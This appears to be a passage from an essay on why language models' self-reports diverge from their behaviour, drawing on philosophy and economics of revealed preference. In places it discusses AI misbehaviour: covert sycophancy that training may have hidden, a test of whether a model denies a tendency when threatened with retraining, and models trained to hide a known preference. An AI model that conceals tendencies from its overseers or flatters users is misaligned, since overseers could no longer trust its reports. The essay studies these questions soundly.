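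The effort prompt is an instruction, though, and models are trained to follow instructions, so its success doesn't show that a reward could have motivated them. The harmful outcomes are a closer comparison, because their effect suggests that the models took account of what their work would fund. But the researchers chose causes that models had probably been trained to oppose, and the comparison prompt had no sponsor. The prizes were also fictional, and nobody measured whether the models believed they were real.

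The result still limits what we can conclude from the exchange rates between lives that Mazeika and colleagues calculated. A model can rank outcomes consistently in direct comparisons without working harder for the ones it ranks highly. Preferences may better predict behaviour that resembles a choice. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

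### Questionnaires and everyday behaviour

Models may describe themselves badly because psychologists wrote most questionnaires for people. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about language model behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five traits, which Contreras compared with people's ratings of the models' responses to ordinary requests.

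These correlations are across models, so they show whether models that describe themselves as more cautious, for example, also seem more cautious to others. Chiu and colleagues instead compared priorities within each model.

| Trait | Self-report against human ratings |
|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 |
| Deference | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 |
| Boldness | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 |

The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18), although the self-descriptions were very consistent from one run to the next. Disagreement among the raters limited the correlations that Contreras could have observed to between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. The correlation for verbosity reached 71% of its limit, but with 25 models its confidence interval included zero. The mismatch on guardedness is more convincing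 because people's ratings of that trait were the most reliable. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded.

Contreras also had language models rate the responses. On responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with these ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was just significant (*p* = 0.04) without correction for multiple comparisons. If language models share an idea of what a helpful assistant is like, a researcher who checked self-reports only against AI judges could mistake that shared idea for self-knowledge.

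The self-reports also depended on the question format. Contreras wrote some items as statements to agree or disagree with and others as short scenarios with four possible responses. Even when both kinds of item concerned the same tendency, the models' rankings on them were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Part of the gap between self-report and behaviour may therefore come from the difference between answering a questionnaire and responding to an ordinary request.

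## Deciding what a disagreement shows

Suppose a recruiter says that parenthood doesn't count in hiring, but reliably picks non-parents over equally good parents in a conjoint experiment. It is tempting to argue as follows:

1. The recruiter reports no preference about parenthood.
2. The recruiter's choices depend on parenthood.
3. Choices show what people really prefer.
4. Therefore, the recruiter has a hidden preference for non-parents.

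A "hidden" preference could be one the recruiter simply didn't report, or one the recruiter knows about and is concealing. Many readers will assume the second, which nothing in the argument supports. Even the weaker conclusion, that the recruiter has an unreported preference, depends on the claim that choices show real preferences, which philosophers and economists have disputed for decades.

### Beliefs, duties and mistakes

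In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believes. His *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) illustrates this with an example from Francesco Guala. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it, but Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio, which he wrongly believes is closed. Anyone who inferred their preferences from where they ate would be wrong about Tony.

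A recruiter in a conjoint task can see both applicants on the screen but can still be wrong about what they are like. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, discusses Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. If we concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful, we would make bad predictions about what Sam eats next. Similarly, a recruiter who picks non-parents because they seem more likely to work evenings may not care about parenthood itself. If the recruiter learned that the parents were just as likely to work evenings, they would choose differently while still wanting the same thing.

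Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that this shows only that a revealed preference theory must take some account of beliefs when it describes the options. Tony, for example, chose among the restaurants he thought were open. Hausman objects that Tony and Vincent then no longer make the same choice, so an observer can't tell what either chose just by watching. The hiring study would have the same problem if the options were "a non-parent I expect to be free in the evenings" and "a parent I don't", because the researcher would have to find out what the recruiter expects before deciding which part of the description mattered.

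People may also choose out of duty, as Amartya Sen emphasised in the 1970s, so their choices need not show what they would enjoy or benefit from. A recruiter who likes working with parents might still pick the non-parent because the director has asked for someone without family commitments. Hausman defines a preference as a ranking that takes in everything that influences a choice apart from beliefs and constraints, including duties, so by his definition the recruiter does prefer to pick the non-parent. But a recruiter can have this preference without being prejudiced against parents, and most people would understand a hidden preference for non-parents to mean prejudice.

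Choices can also be mistakes. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish the preferences that fit people's behaviour from *normative preferences*, which represent their actual interests. They describe four companies that changed the default for their retirement savings plans. Six months after starting work, 25% to 43% of employees were in the plan if they had to opt in, compared with 86% to 96% if they were enrolled automatically and could opt out. Changing the default can hardly have changed employees' interests that much, so many of them must have had an outcome that didn't reflect their interests.

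In such cases, what people say may be a better guide to their considered values than what they do. At one company, two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Some may have answered as they did because saving sounds responsible. Similarly, some of the 70% of American smokers who say they want to quit may be giving the approved answer. But 41% of smokers had stopped for at least a day in the previous year while trying to quit, which suggests that many do want to quit.

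Beshears and colleagues also show how one person's choices can conflict. Suppose an investment costs 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later, and a person gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. If the person decides well in advance, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future, and the investment is worth

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = 1$$

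When the time comes to make the effort, it is worth

$$-4 + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = -1$$

The person chooses to invest when asked in advance and refuses when the time comes. Since both are choices, we need other evidence to decide which one reflects the person's interests. Beshears and colleagues think reports should count as some evidence here, though they wouldn't take them at face value. They add that a wish to impress others can influence behaviour as well as reports.

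Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian consider mistakes more likely when people passively accept a default, face complex options, have little experience, are exposed to marketing or must weigh the present against the future. A forced choice removes the default, but a table with eight attributes is complex, and recruiters seldom learn how the applicants they rejected would have performed. A recruiter who sincerely believes parenthood should not count might therefore give it some weight under pressure and regret the choice on reflection. In Cunningham and de Quidt's model, the manager with an unconscious association also makes a mistake by their own standards when they pick the man.

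### Preference as a disposition to choose

One reply to all these objections is to define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, so that choices show preferences by definition. Beck notes that this definition covers only the technical use of the word, so an economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her state of mind.

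But if we use the technical definition in the argument about the recruiter, we have to use it in the conclusion too. The "preference for non-parents" is then just the pattern in the recruiter's choices, which the second premise already describes. We would have to switch to the everyday meaning to conclude that the recruiter secretly dislikes hiring parents.

The definition also makes it harder to explain choices. "The recruiter picked the non-parent because of a preference for non-parents" would mean that the recruiter picked the non-parent because they tend to pick non-parents. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh, 2020) responds to this charge of circularity, and to the related charge that such a theory provides no causal explanations. It rejects the view of explanation behind both charges. On a *unificationist* view, we explain a choice by showing that it belongs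 to a pattern that covers many others. This could be a real explanation of a recruiter's choice, but it does not distinguish a recruiter who dislikes parents from one who is following the director's wishes if both make the same choices.

Stability doesn't show which preference is the real one either. The manager who favours women when the degrees match and men when they differ has two stable dispositions. Someone who defines preferences by choices can record both, but can't say that one is sincere and the other a disguise. The economists Bernheim and Rangel go further and define welfare directly in terms of choice, without appeal to well-being or underlying aims. This definition may suit a policymaker who wants to respect people's choices, but it can't support an accusation that a recruiter is concealing a preference, because that accusation is about what the recruiter knows and intends.

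Beck describes an alternative called *functionalism*, which identifies a mental state by its causes and effects. For instance, a preference and the belief that an applicant has children might together cause a rejection. A functionalist can give causal explanations without knowing how the brain produces the preference. On this view, choices are evidence of a preference rather than the preference itself, so a researcher has to consider what else could have caused them.

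### Seven explanations of a gap

Each of the following could explain why someone's report and choices disagree:

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Reports move towards the choices when honesty carries less risk | Randomly vary who will see the report, but keep the choices anonymous |
| Lack of self-knowledge | Reports stay wrong in private, even when accuracy pays | Pay respondents, anonymously, to predict their own choices |
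| Different questions | The gap closes when the question matches the task | Ask about the same trade-offs, on the same scale |
| Beliefs about unstated attributes | The effect shrinks when respondents learn the missing fact | Show the missing attribute to a random half |
| Noise or a forced answer | Choices reverse on repetition, or the effect appears only when the options are nearly equal | Repeat pairs in the opposite order, and let a random half answer "equally good" |
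| Weights that shift with context | Choices are repeatable in each context but differ between contexts | Randomise the context and ask for a separate report about each |
| Mistaken choice | People revise their choices, not their reports, after gaining information or experience | Give a random half the information or practice, then repeat the choices |

Paid predictions are especially useful for separating concealment from lack of self-knowledge. Suppose recruiters publicly say they would choose parents in half of all mixed pairs, but choose them in 41%. If they predict about 41% when money depends on it and nobody can trace their answers, they knew about the pattern. If they still predict 50%, they probably didn't. The researcher should collect the predictions before the choice tasks so that recruiters can't count their own choices. A recruiter who wants to keep believing they are fair might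 give up the money, so a wrong prediction doesn't rule out concealment.

A recruiter hiding a bias can also safely answer "equally good", so the researcher needs the repeated pairs as well. An indifferent recruiter should switch candidates about half the time when a pair is repeated, unless they use parenthood as a tie-breaker. The researcher can detect a tie-breaker by making the parent slightly better qualified. If the preference for non-parents then disappears, it was too weak to outweigh even a small difference in qualifications.

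Mistakes are the hardest to test for, because people may keep making them after a short explanation. Beshears and colleagues describe a survey that taught employees about the employer contributions they were forgoing but did not lead non-participants to join the savings plan, even though some of them were losing money and getting nothing in return. Experience seems to work better, since new credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as people who have had a card for at least four years. A recruiter's choices could therefore still be mistakes even if they don't change after a ten-minute briefing. Beshears and colleagues suggest also asking people how confident they are, since the investors who chose cheaper index funds were more confident than those who chose expensive ones. Low confidence would be a reason to look for mistakes or noise before calling a choice a preference.

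A gap can also have more than one explanation. Adding an overtime row might remove part of it, and asking the question more privately might remove another part, so the researcher should estimate how much each change reduces the gap.

### Students choosing teammates

In Caruso and colleagues' study, the students favoured thin teammates but reported that weight mattered least. Noise is a poor explanation, because 73% of the students preferred thin teammates in the pairs, and random ratings would seldom have produced a share above 60%. The students also did not have to show a preference. Context made some difference, since the majority was smaller when students rated teammates one at a time, but most still preferred thin teammates.

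The difference between the questions could explain much of the gap, since a low importance rating is compatible with a mild preference. Asking students how many IQ points they would give up for a thin teammate would allow a closer comparison with the 11 points inferred from their choices. Students who answered "none" would contradict their choices much more clearly than students who rated the importance of weight at 2 out of 9.

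The students' choices might also reflect their beliefs about potential teammates. The profiles listed education, IQ and experience, so students had little need to guess from the photographs how well someone would play. But they might still have expected thin teammates to be livelier company. The researchers could have tested this by adding a rating from each person's previous teammates to the profiles.

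The evidence slightly favours a lack of self-knowledge over concealment, because the students' reports were also poor for education, which they had little reason to lie about. But Caruso and colleagues did not vary the privacy of the reports or pay students to predict their own choices, so both explanations remain possible. The choices may also have been mistakes. A student who only wanted to win the contest would presumably regret giving up 11 IQ points for a teammate's looks, while a student who wanted attractive company might not. The researchers could have shown students this trade-off and asked whether they wanted to keep it.

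### A model filling in a pronoun

One of Gu and colleagues' general questions was whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. In a matching item, a nurse walks into a room, and the model must complete the sentence "What did _ say?" with "she" or "he". Another item replaces the nurse with an engineer. A model could answer that stereotypes should be avoided, then pick "she" for the nurse and "he" for the engineer.

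The two questions differ because one is about how models should behave and the other is about filling in a missing word. The format also forces the model to guess a gender, because "they" is not an option. If it were, and the model chose it, the gap would disappear. The model may also be relying on most nurses being women. To test this, the researcher could add that nearly all the nurses on this ward are men. If the model switched to "he", it would be guessing from the numbers it had, but if it still answered "she", it would be following the stereotype against the evidence.

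The researcher can easily check for noise and position bias by repeating the items with the answers in both orders. Adding a longer story would show whether the choice depends on context. The researcher could also let the model review its answers, in case it considers them mistakes. To test self-knowledge, the researcher could ask the model in a new conversation which pronouns it would pick and compare its answers with other models' predictions.

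Even if a model predicted "she" and "he" correctly, that would not show that it was concealing a preference for stereotypes. It could know about the tendency and sincerely disapprove of it, so far as those words apply to a model. Attributing concealment would require evidence of three further things:

- The model has information about its own tendency that it can use in a report. Accurate reports in some conditions would be evidence of this.
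- It denies the tendency when an honest answer would have a cost, such as when the instructions say that developers will retrain any model that admits to stereotyping. Its choices should stay the same in both conditions.
- The denial doesn't come from a stock answer learned in training, or from imitating how people talk when they are under scrutiny.

The last point is hard to establish from the model's answers alone. Researchers would have to look inside the model for the information that drives its choices, check whether it is also active during the denial, and find out whether the model reports it accurately once they disable whatever produces the denial. They should first test the procedure on models trained to hide a known preference and on models that have a preference but can't describe it. The early models in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment, which chose well but reported badly,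 would suit the second group. The procedure is useful only if it doesn't classify those models as concealing a preference.

The "covert sycophancy" that Wang and colleagues found falls well short of this standard. They suggest that training may have hidden flattery rather than removed it, but they did not ask the models whether they avoid questions with unwelcome answers, so the models gave no report that their choices could contradict. The avoidance is covert only in the sense that a user might not notice it.

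### Choosing, wanting and feeling

Hausman regards human preferences as mental states, but he accepts Guala's argument that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in the sense of dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs. A hiring committee can reliably favour non-parents and change its decisions when it receives new information. Few people would conclude that the committee feels anything beyond what its members feel. A language model's stable choices likewise don't show that it feels anything.

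Wang and colleagues say that they use "preference" descriptively and take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status. They go further when they describe the models' preferences as "private", roughly like those of individual people, partly because companies have no obvious reason to train a model to avoid tedious work. But the origin of a disposition doesn't show whether anyone wants anything. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no access to versions of the models from before assistant training. The dislike of tedium could already have been present then, perhaps because people so often complain in writing about tedious work.

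They also argue that the choices had real consequences for the models, because the models had to do the tasks they chose. That is true only if a model has interests that the work can affect, and the experiment can't show whether it does, because a system with no interests could make the same choices.

People who want something usually plan for it and work harder to get it, as well as choosing it when someone offers it. The models Zhou and Ackerman tested did not write noticeably better when a preferred outcome was at stake, so at least one usual sign of wanting was missing. Further tests of this kind could show how closely a model's dispositions resemble human wants. Whether the model feels anything is a separate question. To answer it, researchers would need a theory of which internal processes produce experience and evidence that the model has those processes.
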